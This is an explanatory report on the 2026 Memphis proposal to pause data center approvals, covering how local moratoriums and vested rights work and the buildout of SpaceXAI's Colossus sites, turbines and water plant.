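# The 2026 Memphis Data Center Moratorium Proposal and Local Pauses Across the United States

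## What is a data center moratorium, and what does it stop?

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt by a city, county or state on accepting, reviewing or approving applications for new data centers. Governments usually adopt one to give themselves time to write permanent rules. Hundreds of American localities adopted or debated such pauses in 2025 and 2026, including Memphis, Tennessee, home to the main computing sites of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In October 2026, the Memphis city council rejected a longer pause on a tie vote and passed a 135-day one instead.

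Under a data center moratorium, existing data centers keep running, and buildings that already have permits usually go up as planned. The effect on earlier-stage projects depends on how far they have got through a series of approvals, only some of which the city controls.

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers with their power and cooling equipment. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which the North Carolina city published when it adopted its own pause, applies the term to everything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility. "Hyperscale" means very large, and each ordinance sets its own threshold.

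Developers and utilities usually state a data center's size in megawatts (MW), which measure the rate at which it draws electricity, because floor area is a poor guide to what it will need from the local grid. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Artificial intelligence*, puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 MW. A hyperscale AI site can exceed 100 MW, using about as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households.

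The biggest sites now far exceed that. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with about 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch counts only the power that the computing equipment can already draw, while a developer's announcement may give the planned final size. Two very different figures for the same site can therefore both be right.

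AI data centers are so large because training a model means running one calculation across many thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, and it helps to have them in one place. Since the first Colossus opened in 2024, the record for the most computing power at a single AI site has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers also rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

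### The approvals a project needs

A developer generally needs the following, in roughly this order. Several steps overlap, and talks with the electric utility often start before the land deal closes.

| Step | What it settles | Who decides | Can a city pause stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase or option | Control of the site | Buyer and seller | No |
| Zoning | Whether a data center may go there at all | The council or a zoning board, unless the code already allows the use | Yes |
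| Site plan | Layout, drainage, roads, distance from neighbors | Planning staff or a planning commission | Yes |
| Building permit | Whether construction may start | City or county building department | Yes, unless the developer has vested rights |
| Power and water agreements | Supply, price, who pays for new lines and pipes | The utilities, often under state regulators | Usually not |
| Air permit | Emissions from generators or gas turbines | A state or local air agency | Usually not |
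| Certificate of occupancy | Whether the finished building may open | City or county building department | Sometimes |

The step at which a pause takes effect depends on how it is drafted. Madison, Wisconsin, halted zoning approvals for new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet, according to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions*. In June 2026, the mayor of Middleburg Heights, a suburb of Cleveland, introduced a draft that would cover more steps. *An ordinance establishing a moratorium on accepting for filing and consideration* (2026) applies to the filing and consideration of applications, as well as to zoning and occupancy permits. DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped nearly everything in 2025. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* quotes the county's list, which includes rezonings, land disturbance permits,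 building permits, business licenses, and certificates of occupancy.

City staff can keep processing pending data center applications if a moratorium only bars new filings, but not if it stops the city from issuing permits.

A city has little control over electricity supply unless it owns the utility. Utilities and state regulators sometimes slow projects on their own. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, refused new large connection requests from 2023 to 2025, according to *Moratorium Nation*, a legal survey of American moratoria (Bommarito, 2026). Michigan regulators approved terms that require customers above 100 MW to sign 15-year contracts and pay minimum charges.

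Air permits are similar. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on discretionary state environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A city council generally has no equivalent power. Developers can also move the equipment that needs the permit. xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that faster approval may have been the reason.

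### How a project can avoid a council vote

Zoning codes divide a city into districts and list the uses each district allows. A listed use is a by-right use, which means staff approve the plans if they meet the written standards. The elected council does not vote, and there is often no public hearing. A conditional or special use needs a hearing, and the city can approve or deny it.

Many zoning codes do not mention data centers, so officials have to classify them under the closest listed use. Aurora, Illinois, treated them as warehouses, and for years staff approved them by right, with no public hearing, according to *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Madison classified them as "telecommunications centers". Most local governments have treated them as some kind of industrial use, according to *Data centers are here, and more are coming* (Gordon,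 2026), an article for the planning group Smart Growth America.

It made sense to put data centers in industrial districts, because they are large, windowless buildings with few visitors, like many others there. But the codes were written on the assumption that industry's main nuisances would be trucks and daytime noise, and that it would bring jobs. Bommarito describes a typical hyperscale facility as having 50 to 150 permanent workers, cooling equipment that runs day and night, and buildings that use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as an ordinary commercial building. Governments in that survey cite this classification gap more often than any other reason for a moratorium.

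A vague application widens the gap. Officials in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, have warned local governments that an application may describe a data center as a "light industrial" project, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* from Tech Policy Press.

Where data centers are a by-right use, a council can't vote down a particular project. It can only change the law for everyone, and a permanent change takes months of drafting and hearings. During that time, any developer with a compliant plan can keep filing under the old rules. A moratorium stops those filings first and leaves the drafting for later, which explains much of its appeal.

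### Moratorium, ban and permanent rules

Unlike a ban, a moratorium has, or should have, an end date. Bommarito adds that the halt must accompany actual planning work and address an identified concern. Otherwise, the measure is closer to an arbitrary freeze, even if the council calls it a moratorium. A city that stops acting on applications without adopting a formal measure has a de facto moratorium. This is worse for both the developer, who gets no end date, and the city, which loses the legal defenses that come with a formal vote.

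Permanent regulation changes what the code allows after the pause ends, and it can be mild. Fairfax County, Virginia, still permits data centers by right in certain districts if the façade meets its standards, while neighboring Loudoun County has ended by-right approval for most new projects and now requires public hearings, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and Land Use*. Loudoun did this without a moratorium, having concluded that Virginia law did not let it adopt one. In Maryland, a zoning amendment before the Montgomery County Council (2026) would define data centers as a separate use, allow them only as conditual uses in specified zones, and set minimum standards for their location.

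Moratoriums can end in different ways. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had already adopted a new zoning district. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers above 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for such limits, presents that sequence as a model in *Bans and Moratoriums*. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers*, its council adopted permanent rules on 12 November 2026, the mayor vetoed them, and on 20 November the council upheld the veto and sent a new draft to the planning commission.

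While a moratorium is running, developers may also not know whether it will end in a permit process or a ban. In October 2026, the council in Lexington, Kentucky, extended its moratorium to at least October 2027. At the same meeting, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington*, it advanced an amendment to remove data processing centers as a principal use in several zones and asked planners to consider a special data center zone.

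### Vested rights

Vested rights protect a developer from rule changes that come after a certain point in the process, and that point varies by state. In most states, the developer must have a permit and have done substantial work in reliance on it. Washington State protects a developer who has filed a complete building permit application, on the theory, described in MRSC's *Vested Rights*, that owners need to be able to plan with reasonable certainty. Tennessee followed the majority rule for decades. Under a law that took effect on 1 July 2025, which Plural Policy tracks as *SB 1313* (2025), protection there now begins when the developer submits a development plan or building permit application.

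### Three projects on the day a pause begins

Suppose a city pauses all data center approvals for one year, starting on 1 June. On that morning, one developer has a building permit for a project on Mill Road but has not broken ground. A second has filed a site plan for a project on Quarry Lane and is waiting for an answer. A third has bought forty acres on Depot Street but has not filed anything.

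A moratorium stops the Depot Street project in every state, because buying land does not give the owner a right to the zoning in force on the day of the purchase. The owner can still talk to the electric utility and perhaps apply for a state air permit, but cannot get the city's approval until the pause ends. The project will then be subject to whatever rules the city has written. If the council has abolished by-right approval during the pause, Depot Street will need a public hearing that it would not have needed in May.

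Mill Road probably goes ahead. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Moratoria* statute exempts projects with a valid building permit from a pause unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. In a state with the majority rule, Mill Road's owner would have more reason to worry, because the project has a permit but construction has not started. The Mercatus Center's *How to Streamline Housing Permitting in Tennessee* describes a Nashville builder in the same position. The city rezoned the lot and revoked the permit before work began, and the Tennessee Supreme Court sided with the city in 1940. Many pauses exempt permitted projects anyway, in which case the state's rule wouldn't matter.

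Tennessee's current law is much more favorable to Mill Road. A vested right there blocks any city zoning action that would prevent or delay the development, according to *Zoning with Vested Property Rights*, from MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for cities. But the same statute also pauses a developer's vesting period during a moratorium, as MTAS notes in *Development Moratorium*. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, because pausing the vesting period would be pointless if a moratorium could never delay a vested project.

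Quarry Lane is the hard one.

Under the majority rule, a project without a permit has no protection. Even an approved plan might not help. The Southeast Tennessee Development District's *Vested Property Rights* (2025) summarizes a 2012 case from Nolensville, Tennessee, in which planners had approved one phase of a larger development. The state's Court of Appeals still held that the developer had to meet newer road standards, because that phase had neither a building permit nor substantial construction.

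Washington's rule is more favorable to developers, but it would not protect Quarry Lane either, because it covers building permit applications and Quarry Lane has filed only a site plan. A developer in Bonney Lake also filed only a site plan, and the city council rezoned the land while the plan was under review. In 2009 the state supreme court found that the developer had no vested right, partly because it could have applied for a building permit at the same time and had not.

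In North Carolina, whether a pause stops a pending project depends on what the developer filed. A special use permit application that the city has accepted as complete is exempt. For other complete applications, the statute lets the applicant choose between the old and new rules once processing resumes, which implies that the applicant must wait out the pause but does not necessarily have to follow the new code. The City of Charlotte describes its pause more generously, telling developers that projects with full and complete applications can continue. Since July 2026, the choice of rules has also applied to rezoning applications, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *North Carolina's 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use*.

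In Tennessee, Quarry Lane may well be safe from a moratorium if its site plan counts as a preliminary development plan and "substantially complies" with local rules. *Defining "Substantial Compliance" for the Purposes of Tennessee Code Annotated § 13-3-413* (O'Hara, 2025) advises cities that each must write its own definition of that phrase. Knoxville's planners proposed a strict definition, given in *Vested Rights Amendments* (Brooks, 2025), that would exclude any application needing a variance, which is an individual exception from the zoning rules. The same plan could therefore be protected in some Tennessee cities but not in others.

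Timing also matters under the Tennessee rule. The Memphis council must vote three times to pass a moratorium, so its intentions become public weeks before the pause takes effect. Depot Street's owner, who had nothing on file, could use those weeks to prepare and submit a complete plan.

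## What had xAI built in Memphis, and why did the city draw national attention?

When the Memphis City Council took up a pause in August 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer everyone had in mind, already had two data centers running in the city and was building a third beside the second. Just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, it was converting a warehouse into another data center, near a gas-fired power plant that rivaled the largest in that state.

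### An empty factory in South Memphis

The company, then called xAI, chose Memphis largely for speed. It reportedly considered eight locations, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Musk has said that building from scratch could have taken up to two years, so xAI looked for a vacant factory and found one in a South Memphis industrial park that already had power infrastructure. Electrolux made home appliances there until 2022. CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center* reports that Phoenix Investors, later xAI's landlord, paid $35 million for the property in December 2023 and sold it to an affiliate of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, for $185 million in 2026.

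Fortune's *Elon Musk selects Memphis* (2024) reported Musk's choice of the city in June 2024, and xAI moved in the same month, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys flagship Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). By September the site was running 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Musk said the job took 122 days, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Is Ramping AI Compute At Breakneck Speed*. The site, now known as Colossus 1, has since grown to more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models.

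The land already had industrial zoning, which left the council with little to decide. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan later called the zoning the only reason Musk could come: "He saw the land, he bought the land, he built this facility," she told colleagues, as quoted in West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. (xAI actually rented the factory for its first two years, but the point about zoning holds.)

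In December 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, the business group that had helped bring xAI to the city, announced plans to enlarge the site, as Fortune's *Meta to build $10 billion AI data center in Louisiana* (2024) noted. An xAI affiliate then bought the site that became Colossus 2, paying $80 million for a million-square-foot warehouse and two neighboring plots in Whitehaven, in the south of the city, according to the industry directory Baxtel's *xAI*.

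Epoch AI has traced the growth of Colossus 2 using satellite images and SpaceX's share prospectus. Land clearing began in February 2025. The first cluster of computers, with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, came online around October 2025 and drew about 210 MW. A second cluster of 110,000 newer processors was running by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more had joined it by mid-June, bringing the total to at least 440,000, roughly twice the count at Colossus 1. Epoch estimates the capital cost so far at $35.8 billion and expects the computing equipment's power supply to rise from 946 MW to 1,531 MW in early 2027.

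xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, as Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO filing reveals nearly $3 billion investment in gas turbines* notes, and the AI business became SpaceXAI. Musk has since announced another name, SpaceXSI, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. Colossus 2 appears in some listings as "Macrohard", a pun on Microsoft, and the next two buildings are named Macrohardrr and Minihard.

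A 4 September report in the Memphis Commercial Appeal, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026), listed five data centers, three in Memphis and two in Southaven. The table adds the power plant and the sizes given in other sources.

| Site | Location | Status, early September 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, South Memphis | Running since 2024 | More than 220,000 GPUs; over 300 MW, by a local legislator's figure |
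| Colossus 2 | 5420 Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis | Running since about October 2025 | At least 440,000 processors; 946 MW for computing |
| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis | Under construction | 312,000 square feet |
| Macrohardrr | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Under construction | 810,000 square feet |
| Unnamed fifth site | 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | Planned | About 660,000 square feet |
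| Power plant | 2875 Stanton Road, Southaven | Running, with permanent turbines under construction | 69 temporary turbines in July; about 1,775 MW |

The status column doesn't show that reporters disagreed about how many data centers were operating. Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year*, a Daily Memphian report on Musk's remarks in August, counted four. A few weeks later, Strebig counted only two. Both counts may be reasonable, since the buildings fill up in stages.

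Most power figures for the newer buildings come from Musk. When he announced the third building in December 2025, he wrote that it would bring the company's capacity to almost 2 GW, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025). He later said Minihard would have as many GPUs as Macrohardrr, which suggests the 2 GW figure is out of date.

SpaceXAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at Colossus 2 and rents out much of the remaining capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to sell capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a rival AI company, for $1.25 billion a month. The deal covers about 325,000 GPUs and could be worth more than $40 billion by May 2029. That total is far from certain because either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

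### Gas turbines in Memphis, then in Southaven

The grid could not deliver enough electricity soon enough for xAI, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It did this twice, in two states with different regulators, and news stories often treat the two episodes as one.

By 2024, xAI was relying on turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis without air permits. In early 2025, it applied for a permit to run 15 permanent turbines. Four months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, flew over the site twice and found 35. After SELC threatened to sue, the Shelby County Health Department approved the permit for 15, and dozens of temporary turbines left the site. An SELC attorney told Scientific American that they disappeared around the time similar ones began appearing in Mississippi.

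The Southaven turbines supply electricity across the state line to Colossus 2 in Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that portable turbines could run for up to twelve months without an air permit. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that temporary turbines above federal emissions thresholds may still need permits. In April, the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over 27 unpermitted turbines.

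The legal question is whether dozens of portable machines running side by side count as a single stationary source of pollution. The NAACP argues that if they do, the Clean Air Act requires a permit covering all of them. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, disagreed, telling Scientific American, "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they’re not illegal."

In May the NAACP asked for an injunction, estimating that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. State inspectors counted 46 turbines that month, 60 in June and 69 in July. In June the US Department of Justice moved to join the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it. In a supporting sworn statement, a Pentagon official said Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to serve national security uses.

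On 30 July, just before the first turbines reached their twelve-month limit, a Mississippi commission signed an agreement that let 13 of them run until the end of the year. The company must remove the rest in stages by July 2027. It is replacing them, under a state permit, with 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1,200 MW. Environmental groups are contesting that permit too. More than 300 people attended the public hearing on it, and every speaker was opposed.

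Southaven residents also filed a class action over noise. An acoustics firm estimated in March that low-frequency sound from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Evidence about air quality is more limited. One resident, Taylor Logsdon, installed three air monitors around her home. A preliminary analysis found fine particles above the federal daily health standard about a third of the time, but the monitors could not show how much came from the plant.

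By 2026, the noisiest and most heavily contested part of the operation, its power plant, was in another state, where a Memphis ordinance has no force. The Memphis council could at most limit the demand for electricity that the plant had to meet.

### A water plant on goodwill

Water advocates had a grievance inside the city limits. Colossus 1 cools its computers with drinking water, millions of gallons of it by the account of Justin Pearson, the state representative whose district includes the neighborhood. xAI had promised a plant that would recycle wastewater for the purpose. (Colossus 2 seems to matter less here, since Epoch AI lists only air-cooled equipment there.)

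The council helped the project in 2025 by voting to sell xAI the land (Hardiman, *Memphis City Council gives final approval to xAI land deal*, Daily Memphian). Councilwoman Yolanda Cooper-Sutton cast the only committee vote against the sale, according to the Memphis Flyer, a local weekly. She told the company's representative that Musk "does not do good business", and the committee's chair cut her microphone.

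Construction stopped with the plant partly finished. Doug McGowen, head of the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, told the council that he had learned of the halt "at the same time as everyone else". He said xAI had restructured and brought in a new engineering team, and that SpaceXAI's president now thought work could restart in the first quarter of 2027. The Daily Memphian's *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* (Hardiman) reported that the company had "once again" said it would restart.

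The city could not make it do so, because officials had never secured a binding agreement. City attorney Tannera George Gibson acknowledged under questioning that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership."

Lack of money does not seem to be holding up the plant. Sarah Houston, who directs the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer, told the council that finishing it would cost another $100 million. Anthropic's payments, at $1.25 billion a month, would cover that in less than three days. Councilman Jeff Warren's explanation was that the company was "in a race against time" and had not chosen to build in ways that spare water. This dispute was probably the strongest argument for written rules, because the city had wanted the plant and sold the land for it but still had no way to get it built.

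### What Memphis got in return

Supporters cite large investment figures. xAI and the Chamber have said the company put $12 billion into the former Electrolux factory alone. In 2025, Mark White, a Republican state representative, spoke of "up to $60 billion in the years to come" on the Memphis television station WREG. Mississippi's governor has called the Southaven expansion, at more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in his state's history.

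But most of that money buys chips, which create few jobs. Southaven's mayor expected the buildout there to bring just over 100. A Musk supporter's post on X, copied to the forum Free Republic as *SpaceXAI has become a major force for good in Memphis* (SmokingJoe, 2026), claims almost 3,000 local employees. The post gives no source for that number, which is many times Bommarito's figure for a typical hyperscale facility. It also lists the water plant among the company's good works.

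Taxes are the better documented benefit. Companies that come to Memphis typically negotiate property tax cuts of as much as 75% for a set term, but Mayor Paul Young said xAI asked for none. Still, Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* found that the expected bill, a little over $30 million in combined city and county taxes, was much lower than the reported investment implied. The bill is about 0.25% of the reported $12 billion. The Daily Memphian described the result as a tax break, although xAI had not formally received one.

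xAI's tax bill is rising as Colossus 2 is added to the tax rolls. Shelby County received $12.5 million from xAI for 2025, and its assessor projected almost $28 million for the next bill, according to the Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*.

In August 2025 the council voted 11-0 to direct part of the city's own revenue to the neighborhoods around the data centers (Dries, 2025, *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue*). The Community Benefit Ordinance is looser than politicians usually describe it. Under *Ordinance No. 5953* (City of Memphis), the city sets aside an amount equal to 25% of the property tax it collects on AI sites and equipment, for use within five miles of them. But the council must appropriate the money each year and may appropriate less. If another public body spends money specifically on the same areas, the city's contribution falls by that amount.

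The ordinance also includes the $100 million figure that supporters like to quote. That figure is a goal, and it counts spending by other public bodies. Once the total reaches that amount, the council must review whether to continue.

For fiscal 2026 the 25% share came to about $3.3 million, which implies that the city collected around $13 million. That is slightly more than the $12 million Young had projected for the first year in a City of Memphis bulletin rebutting critics who expected "pennies". At $3.3 million a year, reaching $100 million would take about 30 years. The pace depends almost entirely on how much more SpaceXAI builds inside the city, so the ordinance gives the neighborhoods a financial stake in an expansion that many of their residents oppose.

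Young presented a spending plan to the council in July 2026, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The Memphis Flyer reported that the version before the council in August would put the largest share, $1.4 million, into home repairs. It would also provide $500,000 for cleanup crews, $300,000 for work on blighted property, $100,000 for environmental monitoring, and $20,000 for window air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers for people living nearby. Haslam (2026), in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*, reported that by November the city had put the first $2 million toward a home repair program offering low-income residents up to $25,000 each.

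### The fourth data center

In late July 2026, Musk posted on X about a new data center in Memphis called Minihard. Hardiman (2026) reported on the post on 30 July in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, interpreting it as an apparent acknowledgment that the building already existed. It would be the company's fourth data center in the area.

Council members said they learned of xAI's construction on X, like everyone else. JB Smiley Jr., one of the sponsors of the pause, said he decided to propose it after learning from social media that construction was under way. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that he told a council meeting on 18 August that residents had not known either. Justin Pearson, who was running for Congress, said the company had done the work "right under our noses."

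xAI had filed for a $659 million building permit at 5414 Tulane Road by early March. *Elon Musk’s xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported the filing on a trade site on 4 March. Strebig's list gives that address for Minihard. Anyone following permit filings could have known about a four-story building next to Colossus 2 almost five months before Musk's post. They might not have known its purpose, which Data Center Map's *5414 Tulane Road* notes the company had not disclosed.

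Smiley's complaint can be true even though the filing was public. The company owned the land and the zoning already allowed the use, so nobody had to notify the council. The same had happened two years earlier with the Electrolux factory, where xAI's arrival was largely a surprise, according to the Memphis Flyer. Southaven's politicians got slightly more notice but could not share it. Jerome signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the company revealed its project there.

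A pause would not necessarily have stopped Minihard, whose permit application was already months old. But the announcement gave the sponsors a new example of how little the existing rules required of developers, at a time when Musk was promising many more buildings. On an earnings call on 4 August, he said the company wanted 20 GW of data center capacity by 2027, about twenty times the computing load of Colossus 2.

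### Why the rest of the country noticed

A temporary zoning measure in Memphis would not normally make national news, and two other Tennessee governments, Nashville and Knox County, had already adopted pauses. Hardiman pointed out before the first vote that the measure was also unlikely to affect Musk's existing local data centers, because all of them stood in industrial districts.

Three national outlets covered the council's votes, each with its own emphasis. E&E News, which specializes in energy and environmental policy, reported the first vote in August. Wittenberg introduced Memphis there as the city that hosts Musk's data centers and set its proposal against an explosion of similar pauses across the country. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) described the city in October as a data center "hotspot" driven by Musk's company. For CNN, Gainor and Reiss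 (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, led with the conflict: an earlier meeting had ended in protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall. (CBS and CNN also differed on how long the rejected pause would have lasted.)

Two of the three introduced Memphis through Musk. His fame had just grown because SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June share offering and his estimated wealth briefly passed $1 trillion. The new development in August 2026 was that the city might stop approving data centers. Musk had already been in Memphis for two years, so his presence alone doesn't explain why reporters turned to a council agenda that month. Most places that adopt a pause are deciding whether to let the industry in, but Memphis already had data centers, tax revenue from them and complaints about them. The Chamber also contrasted Memphis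 with other places when it urged a "no" vote, arguing that other communities resist data centers because they lack the power, water or infrastructure that Memphis has.

The site's importance to AI explains less about the council vote than one might expect. Few city councils have jurisdiction over computers that train one leading company's model and serve another's customers, and the Justice Department thought Colossus 2 important enough to defend in court. But the department was defending the power supply of a running data center, which the Memphis measure did not threaten. National security made the Southaven lawsuit a national story, and that brought some of the attention to Memphis.

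xAI had drawn national attention over race and pollution well before anyone proposed a pause. Colossus 1 stands near Boxtown, a neighborhood that freedmen founded in 1863, according to Word In Black, a collaboration of Black news publishers. The surrounding area is predominantly Black and has had heavy industry for decades. During the September debate, Cooper-Sutton objected that the Memphis data centers had all gone into Black neighborhoods, as Word In Black's *Memphis may pause its AI boom then start it right back up* (2026) reported. KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, told Scientific American that companies treat places like his as "the path of least resistance". The American Lung Association gave Shelby County an F for high-ozone days in a report covering 2022 to 2024, a period that mostly predates xAI. The grade is therefore weak evidence of the turbines'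 effect, but it helps explain why residents objected to more pollution.

CBS News' *Elon Musk's data centers are pushing out a family that's owned land* (2026), published a week after the council's first vote, is about a Black family whose land faces the Southaven plant. But none of the three outlets mentioned race in the headline of its report on the council. The dispute gave national reporters people, history and a lawsuit to write about, and the vote gave them a reason to write that week.

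The election is the hardest explanation to confirm. Jerri Green, another sponsor of the pause, was the Democratic nominee for governor of Tennessee, and Pearson was campaigning for Congress on the same issue. The wider political season probably mattered more than their races. Green's name is in none of the three headlines, and Word In Black mentioned her candidacy only in passing. *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (Hardiman, 2026) called data centers a dominant political issue nationwide that year, and on 3 November voters in several parts of the country rejected data center projects and initiatives, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). National editors were already looking for local fights over data centers, and the one in Memphis involved the industry's most famous owner.

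Other councils were also paying attention. Jackson, Mississippi, had no data centers when its council considered a six-month pause on them. Two people who live near the Southaven plant came to describe the plant to the council, and one played a recording of its noise, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Jackson could block data center construction but legal questions delay a vote*.

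## What would the Memphis ordinance have paused?

The ordinance would have stopped Memphis from approving new data centers of any size for a year while officials wrote rules for them. Data centers already running could have continued to operate. It is much less clear how the ordinance would have treated additions to existing sites, such as a new building beside a data center or another row of generators. SpaceXAI's known plans for the city were mostly additions of this kind.

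Three council members sponsored the ordinance: chair Jana Swearengen-Washington, JB Smiley Jr. and Jerri Green. The day before the first vote, the Memphis Flyer listed Yolanda Cooper-Sutton instead of Green, in a report that noted how few details were available. Green is almost certainly correct, because the Flyer named Green after the meeting, as did Word In Black's *Memphis wants to hit pause on Musk's data center boom* (2026). The mistake is understandable because Cooper-Sutton had opposed the company since 2024. By September she was working on her own framework with county commissioner Erika Sugarmon, and complained that the council had told her she could not move it forward.

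### Which permits the city would have withheld

The ordinance's title describes a "temporary moratorium on the acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of zoning, land use and building permits, plus "other associated infrastructure permits". *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*, a 512 Pixels blog post from the night of a council vote, quotes the title.

Those four nouns cover different stages of a project. Pausing "acceptance" would have kept developers from filing new applications to hold a place in line. Pausing "processing" would have frozen applications that staff already had, and pausing "approval" and "issuance" would have stopped developers whose plans had passed review but who did not yet have a permit. As written, the ordinance would have halted pending projects as well as future ones, although Tennessee's vested rights law might have protected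 some of them.

In *Council committee passes data center pause*, Samuel Hardiman of the Daily Memphian, working from a copy of the ordinance, summarized it as a block on building permits and site plans. These mattered most in Memphis because SpaceXAI had put its data centers in industrial districts, where it needed no rezoning. A pause on zoning changes alone would not have affected the company.

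The data centers that Hardiman had thought unlikely to be affected were safe mainly because they already existed. A new building next door would need a building permit in any district, so industrial zoning would not have protected it.

The pause would have applied only inside the city limits, although the code the council wanted to amend also covers Shelby County and a joint city-county office handles the applications. During the one-year pause, that office could presumably have turned away a data center in Memphis and accepted one a few miles outside it. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer noticed this problem and, according to the Memphis Flyer, asked for a joint ordinance at the second vote.

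### What the year was for

*City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* (Dries, 2026) reported the day before the second vote that the pause's official purpose was to let the city write data center rules into the Unified Development Code. Swearengen-Washington, a sponsor, promised a review of noise, environmental impact and strain on infrastructure, and also wanted community benefit arrangements, training programs and hiring commitments. Smiley, another sponsor, pointed out that the city had no rules on how close a data center could be to a school or a neighborhood.

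A zoning code can easily require a buffer or set a noise limit at the property line, but it is poorly suited to hiring commitments, which usually need a contract with the company. Memphis had already learned from the unfinished water plant that a promise made without a contract might not be kept, so the council would probably have needed a contract as well as a zoning amendment.

Two council members brought outlines of possible rules to the September meeting. Philip Spinosa's covered environmental compliance, electricity bills and infrastructure costs, the aquifer, protection for residents, and local jobs. Jeff Warren's was narrower and more concrete. He would have banned data centers that use large amounts of water for cooling, and he wanted public disclosure and penalties. Houston added turbines to the list, along with a ban on city officials signing nondisclosure agreements.

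These outlines raised the possibility that the pause could end early. Allan Wade, the council's attorney, told members that a framework like Spinosa's would "move the ball down the road faster than a year". He said the city would no longer need the moratorium once it had rules in place, and warned that a city cannot continue one indefinitely.

Wade was describing how a moratorium ought to work, not a clause that would end it automatically. Without such a clause, the council would have had to repeal the ordinance or wait for it to expire. A repeal would have required another ordinance and three more votes, and an extension presumably would have too.

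Word In Black and the Flyer both described the measure at some length, but neither mentions an exemption for pending applications or a hardship process through which an owner could ask for an exception. If the ordinance had neither, an owner with a good case for an exception could only have lobbied the council or sued. Councilwoman Janika White asked in committee whether the pause would expose the city to litigation.

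Swearengen-Washington said the measure was "not a ban, but it's a pause". Word In Black also reports that she emphasized it would not block any new projects. She must have meant that it would not block them permanently, since the measure was designed to block new projects for a year.

### What counted as a data center

The Memphis Flyer published the ordinance's definition, which covered buildings, other structures and whole campuses "primarily designed" to hold or run computer servers, data storage, networking or telecommunications equipment, or any other electronic system that processes, transmits or stores digital information. It also covered all "associated cooling systems, backup generators, substations, battery storage, mechanical equipment, and supporting infrastructure".

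The ordinance set no minimum size for a data center, in megawatts or square feet, so excluding small facilities would have depended on the word "primarily." A server room inside a hospital would not have been paused, because the building is primarily a hospital. But if the hospital had wanted to put the same servers in a small building across the parking lot, that building would have counted as a data center and had to wait a year.

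The mention of telecommunications broadens the definition further. The definition would cover a telephone company's switching station and, read literally, a cell tower, since that is a structure designed for operating telecommunications equipment. The sponsors probably did not intend to pause cell towers.

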